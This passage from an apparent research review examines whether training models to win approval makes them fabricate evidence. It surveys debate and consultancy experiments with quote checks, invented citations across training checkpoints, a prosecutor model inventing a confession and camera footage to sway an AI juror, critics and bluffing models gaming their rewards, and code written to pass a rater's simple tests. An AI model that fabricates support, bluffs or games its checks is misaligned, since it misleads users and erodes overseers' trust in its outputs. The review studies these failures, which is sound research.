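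The consultants' result looks like a small version of what Wen and colleagues found, but a quote check was running throughout. Believing unverified quotations may account for some of it, given the judge's habits. The mistakes of human judges point mainly to cherry-picking, though. The team read all 161 wrong verdicts among 953 in the main human experiment and recorded what had caused each one, sometimes giving several causes:

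| Cause of a wrong verdict | Share of mistaken consultancies | Share of mistaken debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence out of a consultant with the wrong answer | 74% | (does not apply) |
| Judge went along with such a consultant despite no plausible evidence | 14% | (does not apply) |
| The side with the right answer chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| Judge misread or overlooked something | 11% | 25% |

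Consultants with wrong answers often quoted real lines that seemed to support them and avoided the lines that would have proved them wrong. Judges asked questions to draw out the missing evidence but usually failed, and they couldn't tell a consultant who was hiding a passage from one who had nothing to hide. The listed causes of judges' mistakes did not include believing an invented quotation, though some of the overly trusting judges may have done so. After an earlier round of the work, 13 of the 16 judges who answered a questionnaire said they relied mostly on quotations.

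Even when invented quotations were exposed, selective quotation remained a good way to win approval for a wrong answer. An opponent can help by supplying the omitted passage, and in most debates where the judge chose the wrong answer, the opponent failed to do this well. Wen and colleagues later trained their task-specific reward model on judgements collected in this project.

### A replication that found no benefit

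The GitHub user AlmightyPeanut, in *Are LLMs really that gullible?*, ran debates with and without the check on 100 questions chosen by almost the same rules. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, argued both sides and also judged. It judged every debate twice, once with the right answer listed first and once with it second:

| | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer first | 78 of 100 correct | 75 of 100 correct |
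| Right answer second | 34 of 100 correct | 40 of 100 correct |
| Total | 112 of 200 correct | 115 of 200 correct |

In one respect this tests the check better than the ablation did, because the debaters could quote the story in both conditions. Only the marks and the explanation of the check were removed.

But the result is weak evidence because the judge was so poor. It chose whichever answer came first 72% of the time with the check and 68% without it. A warning about a quotation has little effect on a judge that chooses mostly by position.

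The sample was also small. The two conditions produced different verdicts in 71 cases, 37 worse with the check and 34 better. If those cases were independent, the 95% range for the check's effect would run from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 7. AlmightyPeanut suggests that a model may need a certain level of ability before it can use a fact check. That would fit the difficulty Khan and colleagues had in getting even GPT-4-Turbo to take the marks into account. Another possibility is that GPT-4o-mini's debaters rarely invented quotations, so the check had little to find.

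### No verification, and a little verification

A 2026 experiment found that a judge with no way to check the debaters' claims need not do badly, even when a debater can invent a whole alternative story. The experiment used descriptions of three invented continents, each about a page long and covering politics and history, so no model could know the facts from its training. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model, read the descriptions and debated each of 106 questions three times. One defended the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one.

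The judge didn't see the description, but in some conditions it could put a few factual claims to an "oracle", another copy of the 70B model that had the text. The oracle could reply that the text supported a claim, contradicted it or didn't address it. The judge was either the same 70B model or a much smaller 8B model from the same family. The dishonest debater won this often:

| Questions the judge could put to the oracle | 70B judge | 8B judge |
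|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | (not tested) |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for 20 questions, which comes from 39. Zero wins in 39 debates is compatible with a true win rate of up to about 8%.

Without verification, the 70B judge was fooled in only about 6 of 318 debates. This doesn't establish that checks are unnecessary. A language model had written the questions together with a justification for the right answer and a line of argument for the wrong one, so both answers were easy to argue for, but the right one may have sounded better. The results don't include how often the judge would have picked the right answer without seeing a debate.

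The dishonest debaters may also have made little use of their freedom to invent evidence. In one printed debate, about whether a blockade had strengthened a country's economy, the honest debater pointed out that iron output had overtaken the earlier output of bronze. The dishonest debater accepted this rather than denying it or making up a different figure, but argued that it was misleading because the new technology was costly and inferior. A judge can assess that kind of disagreement about what the evidence means without the source. If most of the debates were like this one, the experiment hardly tested the danger Khan and colleagues had in mind.

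The more surprising finding is that a few questions made both judges worse. Debates that the judge had decided correctly without the oracle, but wrongly with it, mostly went wrong in one of two ways:

- The judge asked about something the honest debater had said that was true or nearly true, and the oracle rejected it. For example, a judge asked whether the text stated that a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text said that the penalty had been paid and nothing about a dispute, so the oracle should have replied that the text didn't address the point, but it replied "no". About 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes were of this type.
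- The judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater, the oracle confirmed it, and the judge trusted that debater's whole argument more. This accounted for about 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes.

Quote checks can also lead to mistakes of the second type. A green mark shows that some words are in the story, but a careless judge may think it confirms the conclusion. The trained model's argument about open-access journals, which put real text before invented figures, could mislead a hurried reader in the same way. A program that looks for an exact match won't misjudge a claim as the oracle did, but it can reject a real quotation because of one wrong word.

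### Judges who have the evidence in front of them

Quote checks matter most when the judge can't see the source. In programming and mathematics, the judge can see the whole answer, but it is hard to check. Models in these experiments could also choose their own answers, which is closer to how people use models.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had a strong model solve programming problems or visual logic puzzles and defend its solution to a weaker judge. They compared this with a version in which a second copy of the strong model, the critic, first examined the solution and said whether it agreed. They did not train any models. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made almost no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Judges improved mostly by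 accepting fewer wrong solutions, although in one pair the judge improved mainly by accepting more right ones.

The pairs differed partly in whether the critic could spot errors better than the judge could alone, and partly in what the judge did with the criticism. Some judges tested the critic's claim themselves, while others treated it as one more opinion to summarise. One of the less capable judges checked the solution itself in 82% of its correct verdicts with a lone advocate, but in only 31% with a critic present.

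In one of the failures, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table of test cases, invented a special rule for zero that the program did not have, and used it to dismiss the objection. A judge can therefore miss a false claim even when the evidence is visible, much as Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted false claims about a passage on their screens.

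In 2026, another group of researchers trained models on debates with no quote check and no assigned answers. One model proposed a solution to a competition mathematics problem, another criticised it, and a judge accepted or rejected it. The debaters were copies of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B, and the judge was either the same model or the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, the researchers also trained a proposer with no critic and rewarded it only when the judge approved, which is a very simple form of approval training with a model as the rater.

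The lone proposer's solutions to new problems became more accurate over training, although the researchers had expected it to learn to exploit the judge. With the weaker judge, proposers improved more when they had a critic, and most when the reward was based on the true answer. With the stronger judge, all the methods did about equally well.

This result shows that training on a fallible judge's approval can raise accuracy, although accuracy stayed flat in the reading-comprehension experiment. It fits Chandna and colleagues' explanation that the models in that experiment had too little of the story to work out the answers. But we can't tell from the higher accuracy whether the solutions that were still wrong had become more convincing, and nobody counted the false steps or invented theorems in them.

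The critics were rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not it was correct. Over training, they began to condemn almost everything in strong language, for example by insisting that a correct solution was incomplete. When critics had two turns, they learned to say the solution seemed correct in the first and denounce it in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judges rejected more and more correct solutions.

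Nobody told the critics to use these tactics, so their use is evidence that training against a judge can teach models to make unfounded claims. But the claims were more bare assertion than fabricated support, and they led the judge to false rejections rather than false approvals. The critic's role also implicitly gave it a side to argue for. The researchers ran each version once, on one set of problems, and their prompts included a note about seeking the truth that may have restrained the models.

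### Studies that trained debaters kept the check

The experiments that trained debaters on QuALITY are closer to the question of fabricated quotations, but they left the quote check on.

In 2023, Anthropic trained versions of its Claude 2 model with reinforcement learning to argue for either answer to a QuALITY question. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's, and earned more reward the more strongly the judge favoured its side. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Part of this gain came from the judge, which the researchers were also training to pick the right answers.

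In earlier runs with an untrained judge, the debater learned to defend a wrong answer by first saying that the right one might seem correct at first glance, but that the wrong one had better support on a closer look. This formula won the judge's approval through style alone, while a program was checking the debater's quotations. It stopped being a problem once the researchers trained the judge alongside the debater.

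The check in these runs was strict, and even a harmless slip by the model caused a quotation to be marked as unverified. In one printed debate, the question is where a character called Dan took another called Blote, and the right answer is a prison. The argument for the prison depended on a quotation about passing through a barred door, which the program marked as unverified, probably because of a small copying error. The argument for the wrong answer, a time machine factory, had only verified quotations, so a judge who counted verified quotations would have chosen the factory.

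In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained both debaters and consultants from Llama 3 8B, a small model. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour the better of two texts. Here the texts were speeches for the same answer, and the better one was the one a judge found more convincing. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, further trained on human verdicts. Before that extra training, it had agreed with 72% of consultants, although half of them were defending wrong answers. It must therefore have accepted at least 44% of the wrong answers, even if it accepted every right one.

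After debate training, the judge's accuracy was 4 points higher. Consultants also learned to win more often, but Arnesen and colleagues found no rise in the judge's accuracy. The judge could read the story only through quotations that the program had verified. As in Khan and colleagues' experiments, training a lone model to win approval did not make the judge more accurate, even when quotations were checked. The results without those checks are unknown.

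Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, trained no debaters, but they addressed the problem of assigned answers by picking out the consultancies in which the model was assigned the answer it would have given anyway. On tasks with a hidden article, which included a quote check, the model's own answer was right for 88% of questions. Across all their tasks, judges were about equally convinced whether the model's choice was right or wrong. Training on such judges' approval would reward a model's honest mistakes as much as its right answers. Judges rejected many more of the wrong choices when an opponent was present.

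### The missing experiment

Side by side, the studies leave a gap:

| Experiment | Did the researchers train models to win approval? | Who chose the answer to defend? | Quote check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | No, they selected the best of N samples | The experimenters | On, except in the ablation |
| AlmightyPeanut | No | The experimenters | On and off |
| Invented continents | No | The experimenters | None, or a few questions to an oracle |
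| Kenton and colleagues | No | The experimenters, filtered to match the model's own choice | On for hidden articles |
| Elasky and colleagues | No | The model | None |
| Mathematics debates | Yes | The model | None |
| Anthropic | Yes | The experimenters | On |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Yes | The experimenters | On |

None of them trained the same model on the same hidden-story questions both with and without the quote check. That comparison would directly test whether approval without the check teaches a model to invent quotations. Other researchers have trained models to persuade in a courtroom task and counted the invented claims, but that doesn't test the effect of the check either.

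The experiment could use existing methods. The model would have the full story and choose its own answer, while the judge who supplies the reward wouldn't see the story. In one set of runs, the judge would see arguments in which the quotations verified by a program were marked, and in the other, the same kind of argument without marks. Researchers would then search the stories for every quotation the models produced before and after training.

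If invented quotations became more common only in the unmarked runs, that would mean approval rewards them and the check prevents the increase. If they stayed equally rare in both while the false approval rate rose, something else would have to be the cause, and the behavior of Khan and colleagues' consultants suggests selective quotation. The check might also just shift the models from inventing quotations to inventing events. Someone would have to compare the models' prose with the stories to find invented events, because an exact-match program can't detect them.

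The researchers could also show new judges arguments from both sets of runs with all the marks removed. Comparing how often those judges accepted arguments with invented quotations from each set would indicate whether training had made such quotations more convincing, regardless of how common they were.

A simpler first step would be to repeat best-of-N selection without the quote check and count the invented quotations in the selected arguments and in randomly chosen ones. Khan and colleagues' version without quotations used only the best of 16 samples, so it doesn't show whether selection made the arguments more deceptive than a single sample would have been. Comparing the two counts would show whether selecting for a judge's approval favours invented quotations. Because best-of-N can only choose among arguments the model already produces, this test wouldn't show whether training could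 make a model invent quotations more often if it rarely did so at first.

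## Training runs that counted invented claims

Unlike the experiment by Wen and colleagues, three studies published in 2026 counted unsupported claims before and after training, and a fourth counted unfounded verdicts. Only one of the four examined models that developers had trained in the usual way for general use.

### Invented citations at each stage of training

Naboulsi compared checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. The study's three families of open models were two sizes of Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and the same institute's OLMo 2. Each family had four checkpoints. The first was the base model, which could only continue text. The second had learned to imitate example answers, and the third had gone through direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers. The fourth was the finished release, which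 for Tülu 3 added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and methods before asking a model any of the 900 questions. The questions covered US federal case law, medicine and other academic research. A third were about well-known works, a third were about real works that few others cite, and a third were unanswerable because they were about works that don't exist.

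An unanswerable question has no correct citation, so any source that a model offers as the answer must be invented. To make sure the questions were unanswerable, Naboulsi searched several databases and dropped a question if any title came close, then used a program to compare the meaning of each remaining question with the nearest search results. In a trial, that program caught all 30 near-duplicate pairs but also rejected three of six pairs that were merely related, so it erred toward rejecting too many questions. However, the scoring checked only whether each cited work exists, so a real but irrelevant paper did not count as an invention.

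A model probably can't recall a real source for the obscure questions either. Naboulsi reasoned that if this inability were the whole explanation, a model should behave much the same on obscure and unanswerable questions. If training rewards invention, Naboulsi predicted, the model should behave differently on the two, with the steepest rise on the obscure ones.

Every checkpoint answered every question under four different prompts, which made 43,200 answers. One language model extracted the citations. Databases, and then another model with web search, checked whether the works existed. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was invented, and an answer without citations counted as honest. This is how often answers contained an invented citation, over all questions and prompts:

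| | Base model | After imitating examples | After preference optimisation | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 9% | 36% | 51% | 53% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 9% | 29% | 41% | 41% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 3% | 34% | 49% | 49% |

On the obscure questions alone, Naboulsi's statistical model estimates that the rate rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. More than half of the increase came before the training used anyone's preferences. Preference optimisation added 12 to 16 percentage points, and the last stage added almost nothing.

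However, the base models had fewer chances to invent citations, because they gave a citation in only 5% to 21% of answers, compared with 76% to 84% for the finished models. Dividing the share of answers with an invented citation by the share with any citation gives the rate of invention among answers that cite. This rate was about 48% both before and after training for Tülu 3 70B, and went from about 62% to 63% for OLMo 2. It rose substantially only for Tülu 3 8B, from 44% to 65%. The comparison is loose, since base and finished models may cite in answer to different questions, but it suggests that most of the increase in invented citations came from citing more often.

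The preference stage alone raised this share by 2 to 6 points. By then, answers that cited sources also contained more citations, so each had more chances to include an invented one.

Contrary to the prediction, invention rose about as steeply on obscure questions as on questions about well-known works. It rose more slowly on unanswerable questions, perhaps because it started higher there and had less room to rise. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, which raised the chance to 83%. The result was null again, and the estimate was now slightly in the opposite direction.

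### Prompts, internal signals and a preference model

In the second experiment, Naboulsi changed only the prompt. When it asked for at least two academic citations, the share of answers with an invented citation rose from 34% to 74% in the trained checkpoints. In the three original base models, the share fell from 9% to under 1%, largely because they stopped citing. When the prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, the trained checkpoints invented citations in 45% of answers, so length accounts for only part of the rise.

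Qwen2.5-72B, one of the checkpoints added later, complicates the contrast. Its developer released it as a base model, but its rate rose from 48% to 72% when it was asked for citations, much like a trained model's. Naboulsi doesn't know why this happened.

Another prompt told the models, in one sentence, that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. Across all twelve checkpoints, this lowered the share of answers containing something invented from 29% to 8% on obscure questions and from 55% to 14% on unanswerable ones. Much of the invention was therefore default behavior that an instruction could change.

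The model may have learned to give answers that score well with raters who count sources, or it may only have learned to follow instructions. A model trained to follow instructions may invent two citations when someone asks for two and it has no real ones to give, even if nobody rewarded invention. Naboulsi says the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

In the third experiment, Naboulsi looked for a sign of fabrication inside Tülu 3 8B using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the main planned test, a probe trained to tell true general statements from false ones scored 0.43 on citations, no better than chance. A probe trained on citations from other questions scored 0.89. The model's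 activity therefore differs between real and invented citations, though that doesn't mean the model knows which ones are fake. Naboulsi had planned to run this experiment on a 70B model but couldn't afford to.

For the fourth experiment, Naboulsi fitted a preference model to four surface features of Tülu 3 answers, half of them from trained checkpoints: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author names and the journals looked. The preference model had no information about whether a cited work existed. Naboulsi then gave it 3,600 pairs of answers from OLMo 2, and it preferred the finished model's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs. In pairs with equal numbers of citations, the preference fell to 52%, and nearly all of those pairs were ties. The preference model was rewarding the number of citations, and the other three features made almost no difference.

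This is weaker evidence about approval than it may seem, because Naboulsi doesn't mention human ratings among the training data. If the labels recorded only which checkpoint wrote each answer, as the description suggests, the 86% shows that finished models from different families cite sources in similar ways. The votes that Miroyan and colleagues collected are better evidence that people reward quantity, since answers with more citations tended to win.

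Naboulsi's answer to whether fake citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The exact rates are also uncertain. In a sample of 150 citations that Naboulsi alone labelled by hand, the checking process caught 78% of the invented ones, and 78% of the citations it flagged were invented. Partway through the project, the model that checked citations also became more likely to call them invented, although a test showed no sign that this affected some training stages more than others. These errors are too small to produce the rise from 3% to 49%.

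### Training a prosecutor to persuade a juror

Naboulsi could only compare models that others had trained, but Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) chose the reward themselves in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained small language models to act as prosecutors in cases from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor had a numbered list of the evidence and three rounds to argue for conviction. Another language model acted as the juror and gave a probability of guilt after each round.

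If $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial probability of guilt and $\mu_3$ the probability after the third round, the reward was

$$\mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1 \times \text{(a score for correct formatting)}$$

Training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. One version of the juror began at 50%, and a "stubborn" version began at 10% and had instructions to demand strong proof.

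The prosecutor's prompt told it to be honest. But the juror didn't have the evidence list, and the juror's prompt said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. So an invented exhibit was almost certain to go undetected, which is the most favourable case for invention in the earlier break-even argument.

To count inventions, Wei and colleagues gave an auditing model both the arguments and the evidence list. The model counted a claim as invented only if it contained a specific factual detail, such as a named person, object, document or date, that was not on the list. It put exaggerations and unjustified conclusions in other categories. The test is close to this report's definition of fabricated support, and much stricter than counting every unsupported claim.

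Models trained against the stubborn juror invented about one fact per case at first and more than six after 100 training steps. By then, almost every argument contained at least one invented fact, compared with 73% when the model trained against the neutral juror. The models also became much more persuasive. The average shift in the stubborn juror's belief grew from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

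In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor produced a handwritten confession and footage from a pub's surveillance camera, neither of which was in the evidence.

Fabrication also increased on two tasks outside the training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice, where the 8-billion-parameter model's inventions more than doubled. Approval training clearly made models fabricate more often in these runs, but it's less certain that the inventions produced the approval. Across 8,800 arguments, invention was associated with a higher final belief in guilt even after adjustments for the case, the prompt and the model, but so was plain logical argument.

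Wei and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise claims they had made up. They took 100 invented claims from each of three checkpoints, showed every checkpoint the evidence, and asked whether each claim was a true fact about the case. Later checkpoints accepted more of these claims as true, and did even worse when asked in the middle of their own trial. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrication isn't deliberate deception, because the model doesn't recognise it.

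Every claim in that test was false, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "true" would also have scored worse, even if it could tell true claims from false ones just as well as before.

For any given checkpoint, inventions from later in training were easier to spot than earlier ones. Training seems to have made the inventions more numerous and, at least to a reader with the evidence list, cruder. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, reported that fabrications in their examples became more convincing. The juror here had no evidence list and had been told to believe, so there was little reason for an invention to be subtle. A human juror would presumably have questioned the camera.

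### What reduced the inventions, and at what cost

Wei and colleagues first tried telling the prosecutor which tactics were forbidden, and training it on clean examples before the reinforcement learning. Both helped at first, but the effect faded as the prosecutor was trained further to be believed. In some cases the model correctly listed the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning but still used them in its argument.

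Next they changed the reward so that the prosecutor lost 0.3 for each kind of misaligned tactic the auditing model found. It checked for 11 kinds, including false information, threats and telling the juror what to believe. After 200 steps, the number of kinds per case had fallen by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. When the models had first trained on clean examples written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the number fell by 72% and 61%.

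Persuasiveness improved less in these runs than in the original ones. The shift in the juror's belief grew by 27% and 26% over training with the penalty alone, and by 31% and 49% with both the penalty and the clean examples. In the original runs it grew by about 76% and 132%, although those runs began with a different prompt.

Most of the improvement came from a drop in coercive tactics. Distortion, which includes invention, was harder to reduce. The form of the penalty may partly explain this. It applied only once for each kind of tactic, so six invented facts drew the same penalty as one. A first invention still produced a net gain whenever it raised the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points.

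In a separate run, the team also trained the prosecutor to identify false claims. It became nearly perfect at this but still used about as many misaligned tactics as before. The penalty reduced those tactics but did little to improve recognition.

These results concern an AI juror. Human annotators checked the audits of 30 trials and agreed with 95% of the verdicts on which tactics appeared, but their agreement doesn't validate the number of inventions counted per case. The prosecutor also had to seek a conviction however weak the evidence was, much like a debater assigned the wrong answer.

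### Rewarding only correct answers

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) found in *MedAgent-R1* that rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't stop it from fabricating evidence, which suggests that human approval isn't the whole cause. Their model answers medical exam questions by searching clinical guidelines, drug information and research abstracts. It then summarizes the evidence, citing the retrieved documents by number, and gives its answer.

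Chen and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and had it imitate 38,000 examples selected for correct answers and well-supported claims. From that starting point they ran reinforcement learning with different rewards. One reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the summary said. The other also required the cited documents to support the claims. The results are averages over three repetitions:

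| | Correct answers | Claims with no citation, or not supported by the documents they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Reward for correct and supported answers | 75.1% | 4.7% |

A model twice the size gave almost the same pattern, with 15.2% before, 30.5% with the correctness reward and 4.3% with the stricter one.

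Chen and colleagues explain that the model trained on correctness learned to answer from memory and fill in the evidence afterwards. They tested this by swapping the retrieved documents for documents about other questions. Accuracy dropped by 17 points for the model trained to support its claims, but by only 5 for the model trained on correctness, which apparently made little use of the documents it retrieved.

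The stricter reward works as a gate. A separate program estimates the probability that a cited document supports each claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, the support score $g$ is the average of these probabilities. If even one claim falls short, $g$ is −0.5. Leaving out small terms for relevant searches and brevity, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} \text{correct} + 0.5\,g & \text{if } g > 0 \\ 0.5\,g & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

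where "correct" is 1 or 0. A correct answer whose claims all score 0.9 earns 1.45. A correct answer with one unsupported claim earns −0.25, which is less than the 0.45 for a wrong answer with full support. Under the simpler reward, both correct answers would earn 1. When Chen and colleagues kept the support score but removed the gate, so that correct answers with unsupported claims still got credit for correctness, the unsupported share was 12.8%.

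Chen and colleagues use "fabrication" to cover more than invention. In their main example, the model trained on correctness recommended the right drugs for a man with diabetes and a previous heart attack, but two of its three claims had no source among the documents, and both count in the 31.8%. One said that a drug had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38%, but the trial it named had found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The other described the kidney-function limit on the drug's label and was roughly right but uncited.

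The paper doesn't divide the total into uncited claims and claims with a misleading citation. Two physicians reviewed 300 claims that had citations, half from each of the two trained models, and judged 29.9% of one model's claims and 5.2% of the other's unsupported. The sample deliberately included extra suspect claims, so these aren't overall rates, but they confirm that some cited claims were unsupported too.

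The drop to 4.7% is also less surprising because the evaluation measured something close to what the stricter training rewarded. But Chen and colleagues used different models for the reward and the evaluation, which makes it less likely that their system had only learned to fool one checker.

This result does not necessarily conflict with Wen and colleagues' control run, in which false approval rose much less under a reward for correct answers. The two experiments measured different things. A correctness reward gives a model no incentive to make its evidence persuasive or to keep it accurate, so unsupported claims could become more common without fooling more people.

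### When an unchecked verdict pays

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when a reward of this general kind teaches a model to bluff. Suppose a model must decide whether a computer program has a bug. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. If it answers "correct", no test can confirm the answer, so the model always gets the reward, even when the program has a bug and the answer is a bluff.

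Let $b$ be the payment for the unchecked verdict, $r$ the payment for a confirmed bug, and $p$ the probability that the model's evidence of a bug passes the check. Honest attempts earn more on average when

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

One of their coding models found a valid failing input in 73.5% of its attempts. By the same break-even argument, the reward for a confirmed bug would have to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the unchecked verdict. Here, though, $p$ can change as the model learns.

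Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on two coding models, logic puzzles at two levels of difficulty, and school mathematics problems where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". They call a run collapsed if the model gives the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases that call for it. No run above the rule's threshold ended in collapse, but several runs below it fell to 3% or less.

Some runs slightly below the threshold recovered because the model got better at honest attempts before it stopped making them. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random. The lottery's odds matched the model's initial success rate, so the expected reward was the same at first, but it did not rise as the model improved. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with the checker stayed honest or became honest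 again, while none of the nine with the lottery did.

Runs slightly above the threshold often became less honest before they improved. On programs that really are correct, "correct" is the right verdict, and learning to give it there spills over to the buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov write the condition for a single training step as

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate on cases where the model still wavers and $\kappa$ is the strength of this spillover, which fades as the model settles the easy cases. The spillover runs the other way too. When confirmed bugs paid about three times the break-even amount, both coding models called roughly half of the correct programs buggy.

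The order of training also matters. On the harder logic puzzles, a model trained from the start with a reward slightly below the threshold fell to between 4% and 15% honest. Models that were first rewarded only for valid proofs stayed at least 67% honest at the same reward, because their success rate had risen by then.

A bluff in these experiments is a verdict given without evidence, and nobody counted invented evidence. On the logic puzzles, though, a claim with an invalid proof received the same reward as a claim with no proof, so adding false support carried no penalty.

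The shortened stories in the reading-comprehension experiment may have worked somewhat like the lottery, since they left the models little to gain from trying to answer correctly, though this is an analogy rather than a finding.

Bottman and Oblomkov also probed ten collapsed models on the easier puzzles. These models now gave nearly all the puzzles the same verdict, but a probe fitted before the training still distinguished the two kinds of puzzle, with scores of 0.92 to 0.99. The models still represented the truth, although they had stopped reporting it. The prosecutors, by contrast, seemed to become worse at recognising their own inventions.

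### Is human approval the cause?

In none of these experiments did researchers train a model on human approval and compare it with the same model trained on something else:

| Study | Who or what gave the reward | What the researchers counted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naboulsi | Developers' usual training: example answers, preference pairs and, for Tülu 3, automatic checks | Answers to obscure questions with an invented citation | 4.8% → 56.7% |
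| Wei and colleagues | An AI juror without the evidence list | Invented facts per case | About 1 → more than 6 |
| Wei and colleagues | The same juror, with a penalty from an AI auditor | Kinds of misaligned tactic per case | Down 55% to 72% |
| Chen and colleagues | An answer key | Uncited or unsupported claims | 16.5% → 31.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | An answer key and an automatic support check | Uncited or unsupported claims | 16.5% → 4.7% |
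| Bottman and Oblomkov | A program that pays one verdict without checking it | Honest verdicts where a bluff was possible | 3% or less in several runs below the threshold, no collapse above it |

In the medical experiment, unsupported claims nearly doubled when an answer key supplied the whole reward, so a model can learn to make them without training on approval. The courtroom experiment shows that approval can also be enough to teach this, at least with a trusting AI judge and a model that must argue one side. In both experiments, missing evidence didn't lower the reward, and unsupported claims became less common when the researchers penalized them. Human approval therefore looks like one case of a wider problem with rewards that don't depend on whether the evidence is real.

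Not every such reward appears to increase fabrication. Tülu 3's last training stage rewarded answers that a program could verify, and the share of answers with invented citations barely changed. Rewards of that type usually cover tasks such as mathematics, where nobody asks for sources. A model can fabricate evidence only in tasks where it offers evidence, and it is more likely to do so when honest evidence is harder to produce than the rewarded answer.

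Scoring against an answer key also takes no account of how good the evidence looks, whereas a human rater can prefer a plausible false citation to a clumsy one. Training on approval should therefore have its largest effect on how convincing fabrications are. None of these four studies measured that with human readers.

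## Evidence from other tasks and from deployed systems

The reading-comprehension experiment used one small model, one kind of question and training inputs that left out most of each story. Experiments on programming, shopping advice, advertising, campaign statements, news posts and political argument help show whether approval training has similar effects under other conditions. In most of them, a language model or a program took the place of the people whose approval the model was trained to win.

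### Programs that pass the easy tests

Wen and colleagues ran the other half of their experiment on APPS, a collection of hard programming problems. Each problem has a description, a reference solution and a set of unit tests, with an average of 34 tests per problem. A unit test pairs an input with the output a correct program should produce. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

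Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human verdicts on such programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to learn how people judge them. Most people wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs. To imitate this, the team gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 if it didn't. They counted a test as simpler if more of the initial model's programs passed it. This artificial rater's verdicts correlated with human verdicts almost as well as people's verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 versus 0.63).

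The initial model was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model for writing code, which the team first trained to imitate 2,148 reference solutions. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs the model wrote before and after the approval training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests.

Human approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The false approval rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, and the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. If each false approval rate is based on about 100 independent verdicts, as in the reading task, the true rise could be from 5 to 32 points. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors on the trained model's programs, but with so few evaluators the result was barely significant (p = 0.049).

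The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the initial model's typically failed the first one. In one pair of wrong programs, the initial model's passed 58.1% of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed 32.6%. The initial model's program was clear enough for an evaluator to see that it ignored one condition. The trained model's program was so tangled that the evaluator gave up trying to follow it and accepted it after it passed the three tests they had written.

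Wen and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. The trained model's wrong programs had more branching and fewer helper functions, which are small named pieces of code that make a program easier to follow. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

This experiment extends the finding about false approval but not the one about fabrication, because programs contain no quotations or citations. Persuasion may have played no part in the false approvals. Training rewarded the model for writing programs that passed simple tests, and the evaluators also checked programs with simple tests, so the wrong programs that training favoured were the ones most likely to be approved. Raters who check answers can therefore still approve more wrong ones if training has rewarded the model for passing the same kind of check.

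Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Both times were below the ten-minute limit, which makes them better evidence of effort than the times in the reading task.

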